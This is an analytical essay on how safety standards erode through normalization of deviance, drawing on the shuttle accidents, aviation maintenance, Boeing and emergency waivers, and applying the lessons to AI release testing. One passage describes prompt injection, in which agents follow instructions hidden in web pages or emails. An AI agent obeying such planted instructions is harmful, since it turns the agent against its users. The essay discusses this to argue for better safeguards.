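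Reclassification can therefore weaken a safety rule without anyone changing or waiving it. NASA's requirement to resolve anomalies before the next launch stayed in force, but the foam strike no longer counted as an anomaly. An AI company could weaken a release gate in the same way. Suppose its staff must resolve every "serious" test result before release. If they start recording similar results as items for follow-up, the company can release the model on time and truthfully report that it followed the rule.

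### The February 2004 deadline

The Board thought managers chose the lower classification partly because they had grown used to foam and partly because of the schedule. NASA had told the White House and Congress that it would launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on February 19, 2004. The station was over budget and late, and if NASA missed the date, it risked losing support for expanding the station. The plan was realistic when NASA made it in 2001, but after delays in 2002 it required ten launches in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 the managers themselves forecast that Node 2 would be one to two months late, even with work over the holidays and a third shift, but NASA kept the February date.

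Classifying the foam loss as an In-Flight Anomaly would have put that plan at risk, because NASA would have had to deal with the foam before launching STS-113. That flight was due to bring home a station crew approaching its 180-day limit in orbit. A delay beyond early December would have kept the crew in orbit past that limit and delayed Node 2.

Senior managers told the Board there was no undue schedule pressure. Employees disagreed, and the Board judged that the evidence supported the employees. The Board was more cautious about the STS-112 decision, writing that the schedule "appears to have influenced" managers. Schedule pressure cannot be the whole explanation, because in the summer of 2002 NASA had grounded every shuttle over cracks in the engines' fuel lines, with the same deadline ahead. NASA was willing to lose time over a problem it considered dangerous, but by then it no longer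 considered foam dangerous.

### Sixteen days in orbit

*Columbia* launched on January 16, 2003. The next day, image reviewers noticed that foam had hit the wing, but they could not see exactly where. Over the weekend, Boeing engineers produced two estimates of the foam's size, roughly three and eight times the volume of the piece from STS-112 in October. A log entry on January 20 nevertheless described the debris as similar in size to the STS-112 piece, which made it seem closer to past experience.

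Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, and three requests reached managers. On January 22 one of these managers, Wayne Hale, asked the Defense Department to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for the pictures. They said no, and NASA canceled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known that the engineers studying the strike wanted images, but the Board noted that she had never asked them.

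The engineers heard that they would have to show a "mandatory need", but nobody told them how. They needed evidence of serious damage to get the pictures that would help them find out how serious it was. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired their team, wrote an email saying the refusal was "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

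Ham also had doubts. On January 21 she looked again at the case for flying STS-113 and told Dittemore that it "was lousy then and still is". But she was mainly concerned that NASA might have to delay the next launch if the reasoning was bad.

Without pictures, the engineers relied on Crater, an equation that estimated how deeply debris would cut into a heat-shield tile. It used the debris's length, diameter, density and speed, the tile's strength and density, and a constant taken from experiments with pieces of up to three cubic inches. The foam that hit *Columbia* was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the size of the largest test piece. Its speed and density were within Crater's limits, but nobody knew how accurate the equation was for something so big. The analyst who ran it had used it only twice before and had reservations. He did not consult the more experienced Boeing engineers in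 California who had handled such work on earlier missions.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer. The front edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, for which they had a similar formula based on tests with ice. The formula predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees, and in one scenario the foam struck the edge at 21 degrees. The engineers reasoned that foam would not get through because it was less dense than ice. They had no test to support this, and the wing failed at the front edge.

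On January 24 the engineers reported that they had found no safety-of-flight issue, but they stressed how uncertain their analysis was. Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room, gave Ham's team a short verbal summary. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but the discussion quickly turned to tile repairs after landing. The official minutes included nothing about the strike.

Some managers believed that nothing could be done even if the wing was damaged. After the accident, NASA examined for the Board whether a rescue had been possible. By working around the clock, NASA could have had *Atlantis* ready by February 10, and *Columbia*'s crew could have stayed alive until February 15. The Board called a rescue "challenging but feasible", though it would have required proof of the damage within the first week and a flawless launch.

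### What NASA reformed after 1986

NASA responded to the *Challenger* investigation by spending 32 months redesigning the booster and preparing to fly again. It also moved management of the shuttle program from Houston to headquarters, where it set up a new safety office. The Rogers Commission had wanted this office to have "direct authority" over safety across the agency. According to the Board, NASA did not grant that authority, and each human space flight center kept its own safety organization, which reported to the center's director.

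Later decisions undid much of the reform. In the decade before *Columbia*, the shuttle program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power. NASA gave more of its work, including some safety oversight, to contractors and cut the staff who supervised them. The remaining safety staff depended on the program they were supposed to check, and the Board found one person holding at least three safety positions.

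One reform even made the foam problem easier to miss. After *Challenger*, NASA introduced the labels "in-family" and "out-of-family" so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, but familiar problems such as foam then got less. The shuttle's success had a similar effect. It flew 87 missions without a major accident, and people at NASA took the many changes since 1986 as evidence that the system was safe.

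The Board expected the same decline after its own investigation. It warned that the energy that follows an accident "will inevitably dissipate over time", which it called characteristic of many large organizations. Warwick quotes the Board's view that renewed vigilance alone would not keep the shuttle safe for "more than a few years". Critics of the recovery soon argued, in a status report published by SpaceRef, that NASA had committed to an early launch date before it understood the physics of foam loss, and that this date then drove many of its decisions.

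### How close the parallel is

The histories of the Challenger and Columbia accidents differ substantially, but both began with damage that the shuttle's design did not allow. Engineers concluded that the shuttle could tolerate the first cases, and managers then treated safe landings as evidence that the next flight would be safe. NASA kept flying while the booster and tank projects worked on repairs. When engineers later raised an urgent concern, managers expected them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

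| | O-rings | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in the damage | Worse and more frequent | Roughly constant |
| Earlier warnings from engineers | A trail of increasingly worried memos | No comparable trail |
| When the final question arose | The night before launch | The day after launch |
| Time available | A few hours | About two weeks |
| Safety staff | Absent from the teleconference | Present at meetings but passive |

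The first difference matters most for anyone trying to detect gradual erosion. A chart of O-ring damage would have shown a worsening problem, while one of foam damage would have shown occasional peaks and no steady rise. NASA's response to the foam damage had weakened, so an investigator would have had to compare how NASA classified similar strikes in 1983 and 2002.

The Board's comparison is also not an independent test of Vaughan's theory. She developed the idea of normalization of deviance from the first accident, then helped the Board apply it to the second. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, she largely wrote the chapter that compares the two. But the dates, classifications and foam counts do not depend on her theory, and they show managers accepting a known departure from the rules on weaker and weaker grounds.

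Two accidents at one agency cannot show how common this process is. Both involved the space shuttle and similar budget pressures, and investigators studied them because they ended in disaster. The Board also cites the sociologist Barry Turner, who examined 85 accidents and disasters and found a long period of ignored or misread warnings before each one. Turner's cases come from many organizations, but they are also all failures, so they cannot show how often people tolerate similar warnings without harm.

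The two accidents support the narrower claim that an organization can repeat the process after a public investigation has described it in detail. The procedures NASA had revised because of *Challenger* still allowed Dittemore and Ham to put off the foam question until *Columbia* had flown.

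## Why small reductions in testing go unnoticed

Both shuttle accidents happened at one agency, but safety checks have slipped in a similar way elsewhere. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific after a mechanism that tilted its tail wore out. Over the previous 15 years the airline had greased and inspected that mechanism less and less often. In *Why we need new accident models*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker traces these changes and argues that each made sense to the people who agreed to it.

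### How an airline stretched its inspections

The tail tilted when a motor turned a long screw inside a nut. Without enough grease, the screw wore away the nut's thread, and if the thread failed, the pilots could no longer control the plane's pitch. Douglas, the manufacturer, originally recommended greasing the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. After a year of flying, airlines reported that the thread was wearing much faster than predicted, so Douglas added an inspection every 3,600 hours to measure the wear.

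| | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas's recommendation | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| Alaska Airlines, 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| 1996 | 2,550 | 9,550 |

Some of these increases were by-products of other decisions. In 1985 mechanics greased the screw at every second "B check", a routine service done every 350 hours. When the interval between B checks rose to 500 hours, the greasing interval rose with it. In 1996 greasing moved to a task card that called for it every eight months, with no limit in flight hours. After 1985 no single step lengthened the greasing interval by more than about 60 percent, but by 1996 it was at least seven times Douglas's figure.

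An AI company could lose testing time without anyone deciding to cut it. Suppose its outside evaluators get half the time between the end of training and the launch. Whenever the launch team shortens that period, the evaluators have fewer days to test.

In 1997 mechanics inspected the plane that later crashed and found wear of exactly 0.040 inches, the most the rules allowed. Six days later, after a second and more favorable measurement, the airline returned it to service. Mechanics did not have to record these measurements, so nobody could look back and see the wear building up. Dekker writes of the inspection intervals, "No rules were violated, no laws broken." The greasing may have violated the rules, however, because the screw that investigators recovered from the sea floor showed no evidence of adequate grease from the last scheduled service.

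### Rasmussen, Snook and Dekker on drift

Dekker draws on the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The organization goes broke past the first boundary, staff have more work than they will accept past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third. Managers steer away from the first by cutting costs, and staff steer away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job. Both movements tend to bring the work closer to the third. A safety campaign can push back, but only while it continues. People also vary how they work from day to day, and once they are close to the third boundary, an ordinary variation can take them over it.

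Extra layers of protection can hide a gradual loss of safety. When one of several safeguards lapses, nothing visible happens, so nobody notices. Rasmussen's example is a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. People in separate departments had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, each trying to be efficient. None of them could see how much of the ship's safety margin the others had used.

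A computer simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift that Rasmussen described. His account is therefore at least consistent, but the simulation is built on his assumptions, so it cannot show that real organizations behave this way.

In April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Investigators spent almost two years on the case and found no culprit. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, an army officer, completed his explanation of the shootdown with what he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

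The three accounts differ mainly in what they describe as changing. Snook's term covers a growing gap between the manual and the work. At Alaska Airlines, the manual changed too. An auditor could have found that the 1996 inspections matched the 1996 schedule exactly, and would have needed Douglas's original figures to see the change. Dekker's term, drift into failure, includes such cases, in which airlines, manufacturers and regulators revise the rules together in small steps. Rasmussen is more concerned with why the changes tend in a particular direction.

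### Production pressure

Deadlines, budgets and competitors create production pressure, which affects safety through many small trade-offs in which only one side is easy to measure. Dekker points out that an airline knows immediately how much time and money it saves by extending a maintenance interval, but it has no comparable figure for the safety it gives up. Each safe landing looks like evidence that it gave up none, so the airline becomes more confident that the old interval was too cautious.

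*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) examined 33 papers from medicine, rail, oil and other dangerous industries, and found production pressure among the most consistent themes. Some clinicians disconnect a patient's monitors before an operation is over so that the next one can start sooner. Some train drivers have gradually changed how they interpret signals to keep their trains moving. One of the papers describes a cycle in which a new organization sets strict limits and has few accidents. Its managers then focus more on the drawbacks of caution and loosen the limits until something goes badly wrong.

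Shorter AI safety tests tend to find fewer dangers, so shortening them can make a system look safer. A company that cuts its tests from six weeks to five can launch a week earlier and then use the cleaner report to justify less testing next time.

### False assurance from past success

A run of successes is evidence of safety, but usually weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that every release has the same unknown probability *p* of ending in disaster, and that the releases are independent of one another. The probability that *n* releases in a row go well is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with such a run, statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which the run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

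(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* releases without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 24 good releases, the bound is still about 12 percent.

NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle missions before *Challenger*. That record gave little evidence about which of the two risk estimates Feynman heard at the agency was right. If the risk of losing a shuttle on a given flight was 1 in 100, as working engineers thought, NASA had a 79 percent chance of 24 successes in a row. If it was 1 in 100,000, as managers thought, the chance was almost 100 percent. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to establish the managers' figure from flight experience alone.

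The calculation also counts every flight that returned as a success. Sedlar and colleagues cite a count of 14 missions out of 24 with O-ring erosion. The design required the rings to come back undamaged, and by that standard the failure rate was 58 percent.

A more basic problem for AI models is that the bound holds only if the risk stays the same from one release to the next. A company's 25th release is a different system from its 24th and usually a more capable one. If the risk rose in equal steps, so that the 24th release was 24 times as dangerous as the first, the same clean record would be compatible with a risk as high as about 23 percent for the 25th. If the risk doubled with each release, the record would put no limit on the risk of the 25th. The risk may also have fallen, if protections improved faster than capabilities, but a count of successes can't show this either. The count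 is even weaker evidence for a company that has been cutting its tests, since many of the successes came when testing was more thorough.

Experiments suggest that people also treat a near miss, in which only chance prevents a failure, much like a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants gave similar ratings after a near miss and after a success, and both sets of ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

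In a second set of experiments, participants chose for themselves how much risk to take. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. The online supplement to Dillon and Tinsley shows that in one of these experiments, the researchers gave a paragraph only to the near-miss group. In another task, students planned a vehicle's daily operations using estimates of wheel damage, with payoffs that gave them a reason to choose carefully.

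The people who took more risk felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from deliberate reasoning. If that is right, a manager who knows the 3/*n* rule could still become more relaxed after each lucky release.

Near misses do not always have this effect. Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, in which people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Near-miss researchers explain in a PreventionWeb article that people can also see a near miss as evidence of how serious the threat is. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city could reassure one resident and alarm another. Similarly, an incident report could describe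 the same event as "the safeguards held" or "we were lucky", but the first wording probably encourages more risk.

### Structural secrecy

Structural secrecy can hide a problem from senior managers even when every report they receive is accurate. Each team reports what seems unusual, so it stops mentioning a departure from the standard once that departure is routine.

Dekker gives Alaska Airlines as an example. Before 1985, going more than 2,500 hours without inspecting the screw for wear might have counted as an incident. By 1996 the schedule allowed 9,550. Mechanics often greased the screw at night, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck. They reached in through two small panels that left no room to see. The airline's only fixture for measuring wear was homemade and did not meet the manufacturer's specifications. None of this seemed worth reporting, because it was how people always did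 the job. Dekker therefore doubts that incident reports can do much to make very safe industries safer, since their accidents come from normal work.

Barkett and colleagues describe a similar habit before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators had dealt with small anomalies informally for years, because they could not treat every one as a crisis. On the day of the accident, a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread the reactor's state because their instruments were confusing and partly contradictory. Their training had prepared them only for the anomalies they expected.

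AI companies use several layers of protection, so they may also have the problem that Rasmussen saw in the ferry accident. Evaluators might accept a shorter test because a monitoring system will be running after release, while the monitoring team might have set its alarms assuming that evaluators had six weeks for testing. Several papers in the review by Sedlar and colleagues warn that people may see a new protective measure as a complete solution and then skip the older ones.

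### Weakened independent oversight

An outside inspector may notice what insiders no longer see, but a long and successful relationship with the organization being inspected can weaken the inspection. Barkett and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example. Boeing wanted to respond quickly to a new Airbus, so it put larger engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new plane. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate by pushing the nose down. MCAS was originally a minor system for rare moments when the nose pointed steeply upward. During development, Boeing gave it more power and made it depend on a single sensor, and each time an assessment found the change acceptable. In October 2018 and March 2019, two planes crashed after faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

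The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to certify the plane, but Boeing employees acting as the agency's representatives did much of the safety analysis. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA had come to trust Boeing instead of checking its work independently, so its approval rested largely on the judgment of the company it was supposed to oversee. Congressional investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled agency engineers who raised concerns.

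The Boeing case is a better example of weak oversight than of unnoticed erosion. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks" and that the company's culture overrode them, so the engineers had noticed the danger. The case is closer than they acknowledge to the "amoral calculator" explanation that Vaughan rejected for *Challenger*.

### How the argument applies to AI companies

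Barkett and colleagues think AI companies are more exposed than NASA or Boeing were. Each of their historical cases mainly illustrates one mechanism, but they argue that AI companies show all four at once. The companies are also young and have no long operating record from which to derive standards.

They trace production pressure to competition between companies and between the United States and China. As at NASA, they write, people who argue for caution now have to overcome those who argue for speed. False assurance arises when a model passes its benchmarks and causes no visible harm after release, and the company takes this as confirmation that both the model and the tests are sound. Structural secrecy arises because safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and incentives. Oversight is weak because the companies define, run and enforce their own tests. The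 expertise needed to check those tests also accumulates inside the companies, so outsiders fall further behind each year.

The evidence is strongest for the claim about oversight, because the companies' published frameworks show who writes and applies the rules. It is weaker for structural secrecy. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and complained that their companies put products first, but executives may have heard these researchers' warnings and rejected them, in which case the information did reach the top. Barkett and colleagues also concede that they have no "smoking gun" and that the resignations and revised policies could equally come from companies that are learning.

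People at AI companies know more about these dangers than people at NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, and many of them study safety for a living. Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a risk is not enough if the organization that produces it stays the same, though they admit this is hard to verify. The near-miss experiments partly support their reply, since people can take more risk without changing their estimate of it.

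Given the problem with counting successes, their main practical proposal is that a company should treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and produce new evidence of safety for each generation of models. The same applies to a staged release, in which a company gives a model to more users step by step. If the next stage goes ahead by default, staff who want to stop it have to prove that the model is failing, just as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

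In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to a different practice, the growing over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents, which are AI systems that take actions themselves. An agent may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Simon Willison (2025), in a commentary of the same title, quotes Rehberger's main argument. Companies let agents take consequential actions based on untrusted output, and usually nothing goes wrong. They then lower their guard or stop asking a human to approve the actions, because "it worked last time".

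Rehberger's argument is about how much companies trust a model in use, so it could apply even to a company that had never shortened a test. It also gives another reason to distrust a clean record. The 3/*n* rule assumes that failures happen by chance. But attackers choose their targets and may wait until an agent has access to something valuable, so a year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody has seriously tried.

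### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Once an accident has happened, it is easy to find a series of decisions that led to it. Dekker criticizes accident reports for listing failures that nobody recognized as failures at the time. His own account of Alaska Airlines is open to the same criticism, since he also knew which intervals mattered. But part of that account could have been written before the crash. In 1996, anyone with the maintenance schedules could have compared the 2,550-hour interval with the 300-hour one. They could not have known from those numbers alone that 2,550 hours was too long, and nobody had to keep the wear measurements that might have shown it.

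Research on near misses has the same selection problem as Turner's study of 85 accidents. Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes a research team that studied near misses in dozens of companies and at NASA, and found several before every disaster it examined. This finding does not show how often organizations have near misses without a disaster following.

The review by Sedlar and colleagues cannot show this either. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers and kept 33. They included only papers that discussed the normalization of deviance or of risk, so most of the writers already considered the concept useful. At least 21 of the 33 relied on secondary data, and many were conceptual articles with no new findings. One person did all the coding. Barkett and colleagues cite the review as consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector it covered, but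 it cannot support that claim. The themes also varied between industries. Risk normalization appeared in eight of nine papers on process industries such as oil and chemicals, but in only three of 14 on health care.

Two other kinds of evidence are less vulnerable to this objection. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study that counted the anomalies NASA reported on each shuttle mission. The number fell over time before both accidents. The researchers thought it more likely that people had stopped reporting what they had come to see as normal than that engineers had fixed the faults. The near-miss experiments are stronger on this point because the researchers controlled what each group knew and did not have to wait for a disaster. But they tested individuals on short tasks, while erosion at a company involves many people over several years.

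### Organizations that adapt safely

Most departures from a written rule do no harm, and some are necessary. Rasmussen observed that people practically never follow rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by following them exactly. Dekker writes that all open systems are "continually adrift inside their safety envelopes". If so, drift alone is weak evidence that an accident is coming. An investigator also has to know how close the organization is to the edge of its envelope. An AI company that replaces a slow test with a faster one that finds the same problems has become more efficient without becoming less safe.

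Rasmussen proposed making the boundary visible, so that people can work near it without crossing it by accident. He thought this might be safer than demanding a wide margin that will shrink under pressure. In AI testing, the boundary is roughly the shortest test that would still find a dangerous ability. A company could estimate it by giving testers a model with a known hidden ability and timing how long they take to find it. If they usually need four weeks, the company has a reason to refuse to cut testing to three weeks.

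Research on high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with very few accidents, suggests that drift can be resisted. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarizes the advice of Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, two leading researchers in the field. They recommend paying attention to weak signals, avoiding extreme simplification, watching operations closely, staying committed to resilience and deferring to expertise. Paying attention to weak signals includes learning from near misses, which participants in the experiments tended not to do.

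Dekker's account complicates this advice, because the mechanics at Alaska Airlines did not see their working conditions as a sign of anything. Close attention to operations might have helped more, since a manager who went out at night to watch the greasing could have seen the problem without anyone reporting it. Studies of safe organizations also have a selection problem, the reverse of the one in studies of disasters. Researchers may mistake a lucky organization for a reliable one, because even 24 years without an accident is compatible with a yearly accident risk of 12 percent.

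### Deviance without a settled standard

NASA's engineers had a clear standard to depart from, because the shuttle's design allowed no O-ring erosion and almost no debris. AI testing has few such standards. Nobody has established that six weeks is the right length for an evaluation, so a cut to five is hard to call a deviation. Barkett and colleagues argue that in a new industry, common practice becomes the standard by default. A company can then test badly for years without departing from any standard, and the term "normalization of deviance" would not fit its failure.

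Comparing a company with its own earlier practice solves only part of this problem, because the earlier practice may have been a guess, as Douglas's original maintenance advice partly was. Its engineers had underestimated how fast the thread would wear. Early reports of faster wear were a reason to check the mechanism more often, but the intervals between checks grew longer over the next three decades. An outsider can make the same comparison for an AI company without knowing the ideal length of a test. If models are becoming more capable while testing time falls, the company should be able to name the finding that made the shorter test sufficient.

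## How an emergency suspension works and when it becomes routine

Government agencies have suspended safety rules in emergencies for decades, and their records show which parts of the arrangement tend to fail.

### The six parts of a suspension

In the hypothetical example, a company's chief executive skips the outside tests to help hospitals under attack. The company would have to answer six questions, whether or not anyone wrote down the answers.

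| Part | Question | Answer in the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What event justifies setting the rule aside? | Attackers are using a rival's model to shut down hospitals |
| Authority | Who decides? | The chief executive |
| Scope | Which requirement, which model and which users? | The outside tests, for one model, for defenders only |
| Substitute check | What replaces the missing protection? | Nothing |
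| End date | When does the rule apply again? | When the attacks stop |
| Aftermath | Who examines the results, and what can they still undo? | Nobody has said |

The trigger and scope are fairly clear here. The end date is weak because attacks on hospitals may never stop completely. The authority is also a problem because the person who declares the emergency runs the company that gains from an early launch.

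### What a crisis does to group decisions

The standard account is *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (Staw, Sandelands and Dutton, 1981). They reviewed earlier research on individuals, groups and organizations, and proposed that a threat to vital interests affects all three in similar ways. People take in less information from fewer sources, and control passes to fewer, more senior people. Both changes make the organization more likely to respond in the way it has practiced most.

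If this is right, a few senior people who have heard little from the testers will decide what to do with a release gate during a crisis. The theory does not imply that they will suspend it. Rigidity could protect the tests at a company that usually runs them in full, but it would work against them where launching is the habit. Staw and colleagues discussed both useful and harmful consequences of rigidity.

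Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, suggests the opposite. It holds that people who expect a loss will take gambles they would otherwise refuse. A company about to fall behind might therefore do something it has never done before, such as release an untested model. George (2006) combined the two theories to predict how organizations respond to threats to their legitimacy. The question was still open when DeBode and Mazzei (2025) reviewed the research on threat and rigidity in *Old Habits Die Hard* and asked for clearer work on which threats cause rigid responses and when.

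This research is too unsettled to support a prediction that a crisis will make a company drop its tests. It better supports the modest precaution of deciding, before a crisis, whom the decision-makers must hear from. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends methods from high-reliability organizations and from crew resource management, which trains flight crews to share information and speak up to the captain.

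### Drugs without consent in the Gulf War

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the US Defense Department feared that its troops would face nerve gas and botulinum toxin. It had a pill and a vaccine that might protect them, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved either for this use. US law treats such drugs as investigational and generally requires the informed consent of anyone who takes them, to protect people when a drug's testing is incomplete.

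On October 30 the department asked for an exception. It argued that a soldier who refused the drug would endanger the rest of the unit, and that a commander could neither excuse that soldier from the mission nor send him into danger unprotected. The department also proposed limits on its own power. FDA's commissioner would decide on each drug separately, providing a review "outside of military channels", and every waiver would have a time limit.

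FDA's *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990) turned most of this into a regulation. It took effect on December 21, the day FDA published it. The public could comment only afterwards, for 30 days instead of the usual 60. FDA justified the shortcut by citing the same emergency the regulation addressed. FDA then waived consent for both drugs.

The arrangement was careful on paper. The commissioner could waive consent only for a named drug in a specific operation, only if no satisfactory alternative existed, and only after a review board approved. The waiver expired after a year or when the operation ended, whichever came first. The department had to collect data on any use without consent, and the FDA could revoke the waiver if the data justified it.

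Much of this failed in practice, according to FDA's *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999). FDA had waived consent for the nerve-gas pill largely because the department promised to give all troops an information sheet about it. The troops in the Gulf did not get the sheet as the waiver required, and at least some took the wrong dose or ignored the order to take the pill. The department also failed to report side effects promptly or to label the pills as it had agreed. It did not enter each vaccine dose in the soldier's immunization record.

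The main substitute check was the review board, and it had failed before the fighting started. In October 1990 a military board reviewed the proposed use of the vaccine and recommended giving it with informed consent. A second military board then approved its use without consent. FDA could not establish whether the second board had seen the first one's conclusions. A review protects people much less if an applicant who is refused can go to another reviewer.

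The vaccine waiver also lost its justification during the operation. Commanders in the Gulf decided to offer the vaccine on "a voluntary basis", which meant they no longer thought everyone had to take it. The ordinary consent rule, which required signed forms, should then have applied again. FDA found no such forms and concluded that the military had not routinely obtained consent, so the soldiers were protected by neither the waiver's conditions nor the rule it replaced.

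The power to grant waivers remained after the war ended. According to Public Citizen's *Advocacy Groups Petition FDA to Repeal Rule Permitting Use of Experimental Drugs*, the group challenged the regulation in court and lost because the appeals court held that FDA had acted within its discretion. The group and its allies petitioned for repeal in 1996. When FDA asked for comments the following year, 119 of the 134 it received called for revocation, and only two, one from the Defense Department, supported keeping the regulation as it was. FDA revoked the "interim" rule in October 1999, after it had been in place for almost nine years.

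By then, Congress had given the president alone the power to waive consent, and the FDA wrote new criteria to go with the law.

| Part | 1990 rule | 1999 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Combat or an immediate threat of it | A substantial risk of chemical, biological, nuclear or similar exposure |
| Authority | FDA's commissioner, at the request of an assistant secretary of defense | The president, at the request of the secretary of defense |
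| Scope | One drug in one military operation | The same |
| Substitute check | Approval by a review board | A board with at least three members from outside the federal government; information sheets, training and tracking of the drug to each recipient |
| End date | One year or the end of the operation, renewable | At most one year, with the full criteria applying again at renewal |
| Aftermath | The department collects data and FDA may revoke | Follow-up on health effects, with notice to Congress and the public |

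The new criteria directly address the Gulf failures. For example, the department must submit the minutes of the board's meetings, which makes it harder to hide an objection. It must also be working toward ordinary approval of the drug and have a timeline for getting it. Without that condition, the department could leave a drug half-tested for years and ask for a new waiver before every war.

But the law lets the president waive consent on a third ground, the interests of national security, and sets no standards for using that ground. The replacement rule was also interim. FDA later sent a final version to the White House budget office and then withdrew it, as The Pink Sheet's *FDA military informed consent rule back to drawing board* reported.

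### Swine flu vaccination in 1976

The US swine flu programme of 1976 is a less exact example, because the vaccine went through field trials before the public received it. But the government did set aside another ordinary protection, manufacturers' liability for injuries their vaccines caused. Insurers would not cover a campaign of this size, so Congress made the federal government liable instead.

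An emergency can be the occasion for a change that officials already had reasons to consider. In early 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus that resembled the one blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate almost the whole country. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) illustrates the fear of a pandemic with a *New York Times* headline from February 13: "Flu to the Starboard! Man the Harpoons!" Concern about liability came before the outbreak. The chronology in *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) starts with a January 5 memo in which a federal health official warned that liability could drive vaccine makers out of business.

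More than 40 million people had the vaccine, and the disease never reappeared. Health officials watching for side effects noticed a rise in Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that often paralyzes and sometimes kills. They suspended the programme on December 16, less than three months after the first shots. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release the withheld vaccine, as he recalls in an introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's book.

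Monitoring worked here partly because the harm was easy to recognize: Guillain-Barré syndrome is rare, and doctors could count the cases. The harm from a badly tested AI model might be a stolen password or a hidden software flaw that nobody would notice for months. Monitoring also catches a problem only after some people have been hurt.

Officials started the programme because they feared an epidemic. That reason had weakened well before the programme ended, since no epidemic had come by the autumn, but they stopped it because of the side effects. In 1977 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that officials formally reconsider any such programme at fixed points if it is based on very limited data. David Sencer, who had directed the Center for Disease Control during the campaign, replied that officials had already done this in 1976, though less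 formally. The formality may matter more than Sencer allowed, because once an agency has announced a campaign and ordered the vaccine, a scheduled review means someone has to ask whether the original reason still holds.

### Pesticide exemptions that came back every year

An emergency can also recur with the seasons. US farmers may normally use a pesticide only in ways the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has registered. Section 18 of the federal pesticide law lets the agency exempt a state from this requirement in an emergency, such as an outbreak of insects that no registered product controls. These exemptions are temporary, but a state can apply again the next year.

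The case of sulfoxaflor, an insecticide highly toxic to bees, shows how emergency exemptions can become routine. In 2015 a federal appeals court struck down its registration because EPA had approved it without adequate studies of the harm to bees. EPA registered it again in 2016 but excluded cotton and sorghum, two crops where bees could be exposed to it. Farmers in several states kept spraying it on both crops under emergency exemptions, season after season, until EPA registered those uses in 2019. The pests did real damage, and each exemption request may have been reasonable for its year. But a pest that returns every summer is a normal part of farming, and the exemptions gave farmers regular access to uses that EPA had excluded from the registration.

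The European Union's pesticide law has a similar exception, under which a member state may allow a product for up to 120 days when it has no other reasonable way to contain a danger. In 2018 the EU banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoid insecticides because of the risk to bees. Belgium then used the exception to permit seeds treated with some of them. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a state may not use the exception to permit treated seeds that the EU has expressly prohibited. The ruling limits what a state can allow in an emergency but does not change what counts as one, so a state cannot override an express ban even when its emergency is genuine.

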